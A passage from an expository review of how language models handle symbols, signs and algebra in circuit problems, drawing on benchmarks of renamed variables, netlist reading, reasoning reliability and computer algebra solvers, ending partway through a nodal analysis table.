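To find out what goes wrong after a renaming, Hao and colleagues selected problems that a model had solved in the original version but failed after a change. They gave the changed problems again to four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini), either alone or with the opening of a correct solution, usually cut off after the first equation. The opening came from an expert's solution or from the model's own earlier correct solution, with the new names filled in. The table shows how often each model then succeeded.

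| Change | Problem alone | With expert's opening | With own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 27% | 44% | 31% |
| Unrelated names | 23% | 41% | 31% |
| Misleading names | 25% | 38% | 30% |
| Garbled names | 24% | 35% | 23% |
| New setting | 16% | 23% | – |

Asking again without any help fixed about a quarter of the renaming failures, so a good part of them were due to chance on a single attempt. The study also found that renaming "broke" 40% of the problems the median model had solved before. Some of those would have failed on a second try even with the original names, and the count ignores problems that went from wrong to right.

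The expert's opening clearly helped models solve renamed problems. In 90 cases a model succeeded with the opening but failed with the problem alone, and in 28 cases the reverse happened (p < 0.001). The model's own opening had no clear effect, with 63 and 44 cases in the same comparison (p = 0.08). If the models had only lost track of the names, their own openings should have helped too, because those openings use the new names. The expert's opening also supplies a mathematical idea, such as the form of the answer or a good choice of coordinates, which might help with any hard problem.

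For new settings, the expert's opening made no significant difference (15 cases against 6, p = 0.08). Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of failure differ. But the ratio is similar to the one for renaming, and there were far fewer cases, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference.

A small trial tested a more direct remedy: telling the model to change garbled names back to clear symbols before solving the problem. Out of 100 problems, o3 solved 48 with the usual prompt, 58 with this instruction (p = 0.08), and 53 when it also had to write out a summary of the changes.

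### Names as a source of knowledge

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed how much a good variable name can help. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, a few rows from a scientific table and asked them to predict a missing number. The 20 tables covered fields from structural engineering to medicine. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

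With five example rows, the correct column names raised the median R² by 0.34 compared with the same numbers without names. Attaching the names to the wrong columns reduced the gain to 0.05, and names from an unrelated field lowered accuracy slightly. With 100 examples, the correct names added only 0.04, because the model could infer most of the pattern from the numbers.

Ma and colleagues then designed problems in which only the names could reveal a quantity's role. One was about how far a rectangular beam bends under a load. Doubling the beam's width halves the deflection, but doubling its depth divides the deflection by eight. In every example the width and depth were equal, so the models couldn't use the numbers to tell which was which. Across 25 formulas of this kind, exchanging the two names reversed the predicted relation in 69% of the paired trials. Without names, the models showed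 no preference.

When the examples contradicted the names, the models moved towards the examples to varying degrees. On a scale where 0 means the names have no influence and 1 means the examples have none, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81.

The small losses on PutnamGAP are consistent with this. A competition problem normally defines its symbols, so a model can work out each symbol's role from the text even if the name is misleading. In the beam problem, the name was the only evidence of the symbol's role. A misleading name probably does the most harm when the problem doesn't state what the symbol stands for.

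### What this means for circuit symbols

Circuit problems often don't say what each symbol stands for. Many textbooks use v_x for the voltage that controls a dependent source, R_L for the load and i_2 for the current in the second mesh, and a reader may assume these meanings. The names usually help, as the correct column names did, but they can mislead when a problem uses a familiar name for something else, particularly if only the diagram shows the difference.

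Suppose the two-mesh problem calls the left current i2 and the right one i1. The correct answer is then i1 = −4 A and i2 = −1 A. A model that assumes the usual numbering will swap the two values. A grader who compares each named value with the reference will see two wrong magnitudes and may conclude that the algebra is wrong, much as GPT-4o did when it graded a student who had swapped two currents.

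Circuit notation also limits how symbols can be renamed. I_C, i_c and i_C are three different currents, so a renaming that ignores capitals would merge them. Calling a current j would clash with the symbol for the square root of −1. In a netlist, the first letter of an element's name gives its type, so R3 can become R7 but not C3.

Reversing a reference direction changes the sign of the answer, so it is not a renaming. If we write q for i2, the current is still −4 A, but if we declare i2 counterclockwise, it becomes +4 A. None of PutnamGAP's four renamings changes the sign of an answer, so its small losses don't measure how well models follow a sign convention. Redefining a constant, as in the tests with π, also differs from renaming because it changes a value.

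There seems to be no published test that renames the symbols in a circuit and changes nothing else. Işık and Li describe a measure that would suit one. It takes several renamed versions of a problem, changes the names in each answer back to the originals, and counts how many different answers remain. With n versions and u different answers, the score is

1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1).

If a model answered −1 A and −4 A on nine of ten versions of the two-mesh problem and swapped the two values on the tenth, the score would be 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would score 1, so the test would also have to check whether the answers are correct. Adding versions with one arrow reversed would show whether a model that handles renamed symbols also gets the signs right.

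## Is the weakness built into how language models compute?

Models scored lower on PutnamGAP when only the symbols changed, and in the CircuitSense step analysis Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the right impedances but combined them wrongly. More training could remove such errors if they come from gaps in what a model has learned, but it would help much less if they come from the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models.

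A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives each token information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result for each token separately. The model has to do all its computation for the next token within that stack, so a harder problem gets more computation only if the model writes more text before answering.

### Stating a rule and carrying it out

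Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that this design prevents reliable work with symbols. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 called 9.11 larger than 9.9 and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model described the method correctly and used the same two numbers as a worked example, with the right result. Zhang calls this gap "computational split-brain syndrome" and traces it to how models represent symbols, compute and learn.

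A model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, which it learns from all the contexts where the token appears. Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small open model, continue the phrase "9.11 is a" and got words such as "day" and "tragedy", while "9.9 is a" produced "number" and "decimal". Circuit symbols with several meanings, such as s, have the same problem, because one embedding has to cover all of them. But the layers above the embedding adjust the meaning to fit the context. A three-word prompt supplies almost no context, so this test can't show that the model would treat 9.11 as a date in the middle of a subtraction.

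Zhang gives a short proof that a feed-forward network made of ReLU units can't multiply all real numbers exactly. These units pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so the network's output is made up of flat pieces, and on each piece the mixed second derivative is 0. For the product xy, that derivative is 1 everywhere, because the slope in the x direction is y. Zhang concludes that training makes the network memorize results instead.

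The proof is correct, but it rules out very little. Long multiplication needs only the hundred products of single digits, plus carrying, and a network can store a table of that size exactly. LLaMA2 doesn't use ReLU units anyway. Its feed-forward layers multiply pairs of signals, after passing one of them through the function swish(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)). Because swish(x) − swish(−x) = x, two such units are enough for an exact product:

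swish(x)·y − swish(−x)·y = xy.

Zhang does acknowledge that the analysis may not apply to other kinds of unit.

Zhang compared how LLaMA2 represents 250 arithmetic problems written as an instruction, as an equation and as a sentence with the result. The instructions clustered separately from the other two forms. This difference in representation doesn't show that the instructions can't guide the calculation.

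Zhang's multiplication tests suggest they can. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 had to multiply without tools, either with no written working or by following a correct breakdown into steps.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, no working | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| Five digits, steps supplied | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Ten digits, no working | 0% | 0% | 0% |
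| Ten digits, steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With five digits, two of the three models went from almost total failure to almost total success once they had a procedure to follow. With ten digits, Gemini and Claude still got at least 95% of the individual steps right but made a mistake in the final addition on all 40 problems. That addition combines several long numbers and requires carrying between columns, so it is itself a long calculation. Zhang also did not allow the models to correct themselves. When Zhang lifted the restrictions, they called an external calculator and got everything right.

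Zhang's account builds on *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023), which found that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching pieces of the calculation to patterns seen in training. According to Zhang's summary, models did well mainly when those pieces were common in the training data, and failed badly when they were unfamiliar. The paper is now mostly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models, but its idea still influences the debate.

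### How errors accumulate

Another argument for a built-in limit doesn't depend on how the network works. If each step of a calculation is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step derivation is right about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it is right about 90% of the time, but a 1,000-step derivation is again right only about 37% of the time. On this view, better training lets a model complete longer calculations before it is likely to fail, but doesn't remove the limit.

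The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a solver can check earlier work. For example, a solver who gets two different voltages for node A in the two-mesh circuit knows that something is wrong. If a model catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten without introducing new ones, its effective accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the 100-step derivation succeeds about 90% of the time.

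Errors also tend to share a cause. A model that misreads one arrow may write several wrong signs in that problem and none in the next, so an estimate based on the average error rate per step understates how often long solutions are correct. Some sign errors also cancel. If a model multiplies 100 signs and has a 1% chance of copying each one wrongly, the final sign is right 57% of the time, because an even number of errors doesn't change it.

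*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides data on how slips are distributed. The researchers tested 24 models on logic problems written in a formal language whose rules fit into a short prompt, and a program checked every line. In one set of 200 problems, the premises describe a network of logic gates whose output is off when it should be on, and the model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty. The researchers marked each proof twice, once as written and once after the program had repaired small slips of syntax or rule use.

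| Model | Small slips per line | Correct as written | Correct after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.9% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 44% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6% | 12% | 87% |

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of these problems in 62 and 74 lines, respectively. At a slip rate of 5.7% per line, only about 3% of 60-line proofs would be free of slips if the slips were independent, but 44% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs passed as written. Unless its proofs were much shorter than 60 lines, its slips must have been concentrated in some of them. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest slips per line but solved the fewest problems, because most of its proofs had faults that no small repair could fix. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to success unless we also know whether the plan was sound.

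The last two columns show that Gemini's proofs were usually workable, but more than half contained something a strict checker rejects. This matters for engineering because one slip of that kind in a circuit calculation may produce a wrong sign, even if the method is sound.

### Local errors and combined constraints

In a second set of 300 problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou simplified the language further by letting a model derive any formula that follows from up to five earlier ones, without naming a rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72% of the problems, GPT-5.2 53%, Claude Opus 4.5 44% and GPT-4o 1%.

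The best models handled even long chains of implications well. They had much more trouble when the contradiction appeared only after combining many constraints. In one family of problems, the points on one side of a network must have at least half of their connections switched on, and the points on the other side at most half. Each requirement can be met alone, but the totals conflict. Every model solved less than 40% of this family. Problem size doesn't explain the difficulty, since several of the easier families have larger problems.

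Parity problems, which depend on whether a count is odd or even, were also among the hardest. Suppose that three parallel branches of a circuit each have an arrow pointing up or down, and that arrows 1 and 2 must be opposite, as must arrows 2 and 3 and arrows 3 and 1. Any two of these rules can hold together, but all three can't. Going from arrow 1 to arrow 2, then to arrow 3 and back to arrow 1 reverses the direction three times, an odd number, so arrow 1 would have to point opposite to itself. The benchmark's parity problems work the same way but have more rules, each written as an ordinary logical formula without any reference to odd or even.

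The models' proofs also contained very simple mistakes. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded that A15 is true because "A16 or A15" is true. When asked about that step separately, it rejected the inference and gave the obvious counterexample. Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine leading models, taking one wrong step from each proof that contained a logical error. The models rejected all 928 steps, supplied counterexamples and rated the mistakes as easy to spot.

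This is close to what Zhang described, in newer models and with a stricter test. It also weakens the case for a permanent limit, because a model that can recognise its own mistakes has a way to correct them. But the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do so unprompted, because the researchers had already found the bad step. A model checking its own proof would have to find that step among dozens of good ones.

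### Parity and minus signs

Tracking signs is similar to computing parity, which *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) defines as a product of numbers that are each +1 or −1. The product is negative when an odd number of them are −1, just as −(−(−4)) is negative because it has three minus signs. Overlooking just one minus sign reverses the sign of the answer.

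The parity problems are only an analogy for sign errors in circuit calculations. A circuit equation has a handful of visible minus signs, while the parity problems involve a longer count that the logical formulas don't show directly. Circuit terms are also added together, so a wrong sign on one term usually changes the magnitude of the answer as well. And a solver can count every minus sign correctly but start from an arrow that points the wrong way. A low score on parity proofs therefore doesn't predict how often a model will break a sign convention.

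Parity is a useful test of the architectural claim because mathematicians can prove whether a transformer can compute it. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved that one layer can't compute parity and that two layers can. They also removed several of the unrealistic assumptions that earlier constructions relied on. Language models have dozens of layers, so parity is well within what the design can express.

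A network that could compute parity with the right weights may still fail to learn them. When the relevant inputs are hidden among many others, the standard training method, which improves the weights in small steps, can't find the right ones in a reasonable time from the final answers alone. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* describes a model that avoids this problem by learning to combine the inputs two at a time and write down each intermediate result, so a product of eight signs becomes seven easy multiplications.

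*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves, however, that in one idealised type of transformer, the written working for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. Attention in that type picks out a single earlier position instead of blending information from many, so the result doesn't conflict with the two-layer construction. It suggests that a model that skips steps to save space may make mistakes.

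Arkoudas and Batzoglou attribute the failures on parity to a lack of robust mechanisms for combining many constraints. Their explanation applies to the models they tested, the newest of which were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Across all 300 problems, the scores of Google's models rose from 33% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 38% with Gemini 3.0 Pro and 72% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A fixed limit of the design would have prevented such a rise, although scores rose less on the hardest families of problems than on the easy ones.

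### The mathematics of late 2026

Zhang predicted that the problem would persist across model families and sizes unless the architecture changed fundamentally. Mathematical results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that prediction. QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. The best score was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025.

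*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results that go beyond benchmarks. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Proofs like these are so long that an unchecked error rate of even one step in a thousand would invalidate them.

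But the Navier–Stokes proof came from about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours, not from one model's single answer, according to "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026), and a proof checker confirmed the result. Such a checker can keep errors from accumulating. Without one, a model that gets each step right nine times in ten completes 100 steps correctly about once in 40,000 attempts. If a checker rejects every wrong step and the model tries again, the same 100 steps take about 111 tries, and the finished proof contains no errors.

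The checker can only test what is written in its language. Like SymPy, it would accept a correct solution to equations based on a misread arrow. A mathematical problem usually has an agreed formal statement, while a circuit problem is often given as a drawing and a few sentences that the model has to translate first.

These results refute the claim that systems built on language models can't carry out long, exact symbolic work. They don't show how reliable a single model is when it gets one attempt and nobody checks its work, which is how many students and engineers use it.

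### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured that kind of reliability on easy tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or applying a simple rule to a list of symbols. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar questions. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times, also without tools.

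The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows the five best models. The last two columns give results by the same standard for the mathematical and symbolic tasks alone, at each model's highest reasoning setting and at a low one.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | Symbolic tasks, all 16 right | The same, low reasoning |
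|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 55.1% |

All five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt but averaged 86% when they had to get a question right on all 16 attempts. Some drop is unavoidable, since one wrong answer fails the whole set. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance on each attempt, it would get all 16 right only 70% of the time. It scored 92.4% because it solves a given question nearly every time or fails it nearly every time. Asking again would therefore seldom expose a wrong answer.

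Failures on one question were only weakly related to failures on similar ones. If the four questions in each group were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would be expected to score 77.4%, close to its actual 80.5%. In most groups where a leading model made a mistake, it got only one question wrong. A model that solves one two-mesh circuit may therefore fail on a nearly identical one, though the benchmark contains no circuit calculations.

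The symbolic tasks are the most relevant to Zhang's argument, and the best models now do them almost perfectly, though some of these models need written reasoning to do so. At the low setting, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 tokens of reasoning per question across the benchmark, and its score on symbolic tasks dropped from 98.3% to 57.2%. The high setting used only 204 tokens on average. GPT-6 Astra lost less than a point at its low setting, so the amount of written reasoning a model needs varies widely even between closely related models.

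The pattern Zhang described still shows up in small models. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest and fastest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. In 8% of all wrong answers, models solved the familiar version of a question instead of the one they were asked, as they did with redefined constants and altered puzzles.

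Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning barely helped with some of them. Averaged over the 18 models, the higher reasoning setting raised consistency by 26 percentage points on tasks that apply rules to symbols, but by only 2 points on tasks that involve arrows and pointers in pictures. Models may therefore misread a circuit drawing before they start the algebra. However, Kelly and colleagues chose their questions to expose weaknesses, so ordinary drawings may cause fewer errors.

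### What is left of the claim

Transformers can execute at least some exact symbolic procedures. Two layers are enough to compute parity, and the best models of late 2026 follow simple symbolic rules almost every time. The proofs of limits on multiplication don't cover the calculations that models write out.

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation needs written steps, and nothing in the design guarantees that any given step is right. Training can make errors rarer, but only a check outside the model can guarantee correctness, and only for the part of the problem that the model has translated correctly.

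Neither limit explains very well why GPT-5 did so much worse on CircuChain's two-mesh circuits than on its ladders, which need more algebra.

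## How much does a clearer statement of the problem help?

Ambiguous problem statements could explain some of GPT-5's failures on the two-mesh circuits, and the user can fix them without changing the model. The user can supply a netlist with or instead of the drawing, state the direction of every current and the polarity of every voltage, or specify which method to use. Researchers have tested netlists and step-by-step instructions, but nobody seems to have measured how much stating the directions and polarities helps on its own.

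### Adding a netlist to the drawing

Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *CIRCUIT*, a benchmark of 510 questions, to test how well language models reason about analog circuits. They adapted 102 question templates, mostly from textbooks and MIT courses, and gave each one five sets of component values. In early trials, models had trouble reading the direction and orientation of components in drawings, so the researchers added netlists to some of the prompts. Three models from 2024 or earlier answered the questions with and without netlists, and with and without a worked example. Every prompt included the drawing, so the results show how much a netlist helps when added to a drawing, but not how well it could replace one.

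GPT-4o had the best overall score, 48.04%, when it received netlists and no worked example. It solved at least three of the five versions for 47.1% of the templates, but all five for only 27.5%. Some of this inconsistency comes from the marking, which required every answer to be within 0.001 of the reference value, however large or small that value was. GPT-4o failed one question by rounding 1.1 to 1.099, although a current of 0.0004 A with the wrong sign would have passed.

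These scores are out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, working from drawings alone, solved 84.8% of the textbook problems that Yang and colleagues collected, although those problems differ from the ones scored here. The comparison between prompts is still useful. The table covers the 395 questions that have a netlist.

| Model | Drawing only | With netlist | With worked example | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
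| GPT-4o | 40.8% | 42.5% | 31.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.7% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.6% | 28.6% | 24.8% | 26.1% |

Without the worked example, GPT-4o got seven more questions right with the netlist, while the other two models got a few more wrong. The netlists also declared reference directions. In the line "R N1 0 ; i", the note after the semicolon means i flows through the resistor from N1 to ground, and "-i" would mean the reverse. The test therefore changed two things at once, and together they made little difference to these models.

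Skelic and colleagues also read GPT-4o's answers to the questions with netlists. They found a mathematical error in 7.1% of the answers and a reasoning error in 58.5%. The model misunderstood how the circuit was connected in 36.2% of the answers and misread a direction or orientation in 4.1%, or about 16 answers.

One netlist contained the line "V1 0 N1" for an 80 V source. The node listed first is the plus terminal, so N1 is at −80 V, but GPT-4o put it at +80 V. The question asked for the power in a resistor elsewhere in the circuit, and this mistake alone changes the answer from 3,249 W to 81 W. A resistor never absorbs negative power, so the sign error changes only the magnitude of the answer.

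The netlist did help on another problem. GPT-4o confused the current directions when it had only the drawing, but found the correct current of 1.4 A when it also had the netlist.

### When the drawing helps more

*MMCircuitEval* (2025) reports that most groups of models scored between 2.2% and 13.5% lower on circuit questions with images than on questions in text alone, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. The two sets contain different questions, so the ones with images may have been harder for other reasons.

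In a more controlled comparison, *NEMESIS2.0* (2026) found that a model identified circuits better when it had the drawing as well as the netlist. The model had to identify the structure of seven analog circuits and the role of each component, ten times per circuit. With the netlist alone, it identified the overall structure in 20% to 80% of the runs, depending on the circuit. Adding the drawing eliminated the errors, although the netlist already contained every connection. Engineers tend to draw standard building blocks in familiar arrangements, which a list of node names doesn't preserve. Recognising a building block is a different task from calculating a current, but the result is a reason to supply both the drawing and the netlist when both are available.

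### How well models read netlists

*NetlistBench* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on netlist tasks that require no circuit analysis. In 800 of the 2,342 cases, the model has to state a fact about a netlist or compare two netlists, and in the other 1,542 it has to make an edit. A program compares the structure of the result with the reference, so text layout doesn't matter. The table shows the percentage of cases solved by four of the six models, with reasoning switched off except in the last column.

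| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a component's parameters | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| List what connects to a node | 98 | 42 | 59 | 53 | 96 |
| Judge whether two netlists are equivalent | 90 | 67 | 61 | 49 | 97 |
| Change a parameter | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98 | 99 |
| Add a component | 83 | 72 | 57 | 41 | 55 |
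| Make 3 linked edits | 80 | 71 | 70 | 44 | 74 |
| Make 15 linked edits | 26 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 31 |
| All cases | 82 | 71 | 64 | 55 | 81 |

The models almost never failed when the answer was in a single line. They had more trouble when they had to collect it from several lines, which is the first step in nodal analysis. In the netlist of the two-mesh example, node A appears in the lines for R1, R2 and R3, and the current-law equation at A must include the currents through all three. Omitting one makes the equation wrong, even though the netlist is unambiguous. Most of the benchmark's circuits are much larger, so its error rates don't apply directly to a netlist with five components.

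The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed on long chains of edits about as often as it would if its errors were independent. Its 80% success rate on three edits would then imply 33% on fifteen, and it scored 26%. GPT-4.1 scored 34% on fifteen edits, above the 18% implied by the same calculation.

Ma and colleagues then tried two remedies on 718 of the cases. Letting the models write out intermediate work helped far more than changing the circuit notation. Switching on reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 52% to 81% and Qwen3.6-Flash from 45% to 85%. Prompting the models to reason step by step achieved most of this gain, with scores of 75% and 78%. Rewriting the netlists in PySpice, a Python-based notation, raised DeepSeek to 58% and left Qwen at 45%.

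The benchmark can't detect sign errors caused by swapping a resistor's two nodes. Its program ignores their order because the swap leaves the circuit unchanged. But in the notation Skelic and colleagues used, the swap also reverses the direction of any current labelled on that resistor.

### Declaring the directions

Measuring the benefit of a declaration requires comparing the same problem with and without it, and no published experiment seems to do this while changing nothing else. In CircuChain, Ravishankara gave every model the same block of conventions, and sign errors remained, but there was no version without the block. Yang and colleagues rewrote textbook questions to make the requested quantity and its reference direction explicit, then tested only the rewritten questions. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (2025) describes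 a system that adds prompts about current directions, but as one of several changes.

Such an experiment would also need careful marking. If the two-mesh problem doesn't define a direction for i2, 4 A and −4 A are both acceptable answers. A grader with only one of them in the answer key would mark some correct solutions wrong. Adding the declaration would then raise the score even if the model had become no better at handling signs. A fairer test would mark each answer to the undeclared version against the direction given in the model's solution. It would probably need several hundred problems, more than the 100 tasks in CircuChain, to detect a fall in sign errors from, say, 10% to 5%.

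A question can also leave conventions other than direction unstated. Akbari and colleagues told models to copy the component labels exactly, use a lower-case s and apply the standard impedances, but didn't say what the source label V1 stood for. That may be why some answers lacked the reference's factor of 1/s. Adding one word to the question, such as "step", would have made the meaning clear. In the netlist format that Xiao and colleagues use, "step" after the node names marks a step input and "s" marks a source given as a function of s. The netlist behind one of the disputed questions contains "step", but the question doesn't.

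### Prescribing a method

Xiao and colleagues compared plain prompting with the step-by-step prompt from CircuitSense, as a baseline for their own system. They ran the models at temperature 1.0 with minimal reasoning and a limit of 4,096 tokens. The transfer function test had 1,376 problems, and the transient response test had 3,644.

| Task and model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
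| Transfer function, Gemini 3 Flash | 23.40% | 40.89% |
| Transfer function, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 16.64% | 16.18% |
| Transfer function, GLM-4.6V-Flash | 7.34% | 7.80% |
| Transient response, Gemini 3 Flash | 2.85% | 3.10% |
| Transient response, GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.69% | 1.02% |

Gemini 3 Flash solved about 240 more transfer-function problems with the longer prompt. Of the other two models, one solved about six more and the other about six fewer, differences that chance could easily explain.

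The prompt does several things, so Gemini's gain doesn't show that prescribing a method helps. The model has to write out the components, the equations and the algebra before the answer, which lets a model with minimal reasoning work through the problem in its response. The gains from step-by-step prompting on NetlistBench suggest that this could matter a great deal. The prompt also requires exact labels, and an answer that contains R where the reference has R1 fails the SymPy check. Xiao and colleagues describe the approach as nodal or loop analysis, but neither method appears in the template that Akbari and colleagues published.

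The prompt made almost no difference to transient responses. It doesn't define V1, so it couldn't have helped a model that left out the factor of 1/s for that reason.

A worked example can also suggest the wrong method. The example in *CIRCUIT* has a single current source and five resistors, which the solution combines in series and in parallel. Adding it lowered GPT-4o's score on the questions with netlists from 40.8% to 31.4% when the model was given only the drawing. On one problem with two sources and two resistors, GPT-4o treated the resistors as if in series when given the example. It may have been imitating the example, but Skelic and colleagues didn't test for that.

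No single method clearly suits every model. On CircuChain, GPT-5 did better with nodal analysis and o4-mini with mesh analysis, though chance could explain either difference.

### A specification with no open signs

The two-mesh problem could be written as follows:

```
Circuit
  Node 0 is ground (0 V).
  V1: 10 V source, plus terminal at p, minus terminal at 0
  R1: 2 Ω between p and A
  R2: 4 Ω between A and 0
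  R3: 2 Ω between A and q
  V2: 20 V source, plus terminal at q, minus terminal at 0

The current through R1 is i1, positive from p to A, and the current through R3 is i2, positive from A to q. The voltage of A relative to node 0 is vA. Power is positive when an element absorbs it.

Report
  i1 and i2 in amperes and vA in volts, each with its sign.
  Keep these directions even if a value is negative.
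  Calculate vA through each of the three branches.
  Give the power of all five elements, and their sum.
```

The correct answers are i1 = −1 A, i2 = −4 A and vA = 12 V. The two currents are the same as the clockwise mesh currents in the original drawing, but the specification doesn't use "clockwise" because a netlist has no left or right. If the same circuit were drawn as a mirror image, with the 20 V source on the left, the clockwise currents would be positive, whereas "from A to q" means the same thing in every drawing. CircuChain describes its circuits in text and uses clockwise currents, so its signs are well defined only where the text also fixes the layout.

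With this wording, a model doesn't have to read arrows or polarity marks from a drawing, or guess which current is i1. A grader can't reasonably accept both 4 A and −4 A, or disagree with the model about whether −80 W means that the 20 V source supplies power.

The specification can't prevent calculation mistakes, but the checks at the end can expose some of them. For example, if the model drops the minus sign from i2, the three branches give conflicting voltages of 12, −20 and 28 V for node A.

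A mistake is harder to catch when the model repeats it in the check. Suppose the model takes the current down through R2 to be i1 + i2 instead of i1 − i2. It then gets i1 = 15 A and i2 = −20 A, and if it uses the same wrong sum in the check, all three branches give −20 V. The power balance still fails, because the sources supply 550 W while the resistors absorb 1,350 W. The power balance helps only if the model adds up the powers without forcing the total to zero, and goes back to its equations when the total isn't zero.

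None of the checks can catch a mistake in the specification itself. If someone copying the circuit from the drawing puts the plus terminal of V2 at node 0, the model should return 7 A and 8 A. The three voltages will still agree, and the powers will still add up to zero.

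## What happens when a symbolic solver does the algebra?

A complete specification still leaves the algebra to be done, and a computer algebra system can do it instead of the model. The model can either write Kirchhoff's equations and have a program such as SymPy solve them, or write only a netlist and have a circuit program form and solve the equations.

The first arrangement did poorly in *SPARC* (Sadia, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Five vision-language models answered 1,205 mostly textbook-style circuit questions, either by reasoning in words or by writing a SymPy program that set up and solved the equations. GPT-5.1 scored 46.2% with words and 45.5% with code, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.7% with words and 31.5% with code. On a second set of 495 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% with words and 8.0% with code.

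These scores probably understate what SymPy can do. The models wrote one program per question and couldn't repair it if it crashed. They were told to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter when reasoning in writing, but not when writing code, so a program could print the right number and still fail. The example circuits that Sadia and colleagues print for the second set contain transistors, and SymPy has no built-in equations for those. Still, all five models did worse with code on both sets, so exact algebra did not make up for these problems. When a simulator formed the equations from a hand-checked netlist, GPT-5.1 reached 83% on the first set.

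A model that writes its own equations can also have them checked. *NEMESIS* (Ghosh, Harjani and Sapatnekar, 2026) describes an amplifier design system in which GPT-5.2 writes the equations and a SPICE simulator tests them and triggers repairs.

### How the software builds the equations

Lcapy is a free Python package that analyses circuits symbolically, using SymPy for the algebra. Hayes explains in *Lcapy* (2022) that it forms its equations by modified nodal analysis. Plain nodal analysis expresses every current through the node voltages, which works for resistors but not for a voltage source, because the source's voltage doesn't determine its current. The modified method treats that current as another unknown and adds the source's voltage as another equation. According to *Supernodal Analysis Revisited* (2004), the modified method works for any linear circuit, but most teachers are reluctant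 to teach it to undergraduates.

Modified nodal analysis is easy to program because each line of the netlist makes a fixed contribution to the equations, called a stamp. A resistor R between nodes a and b adds 1/R to the coefficient of each node's own voltage in that node's equation, and subtracts 1/R from the coefficient of the other node's voltage. A voltage source adds its current to the equation of its plus node, subtracts it from the equation of its minus node, and contributes the equation v₊ − v₋ = V. Ground needs no equation because its voltage is zero.

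The five lines of the two-mesh netlist produce this table, in which each row is one equation:

| Equation | v_p | v_A | v_q | i_V1 | i_V2 | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node p | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node A | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
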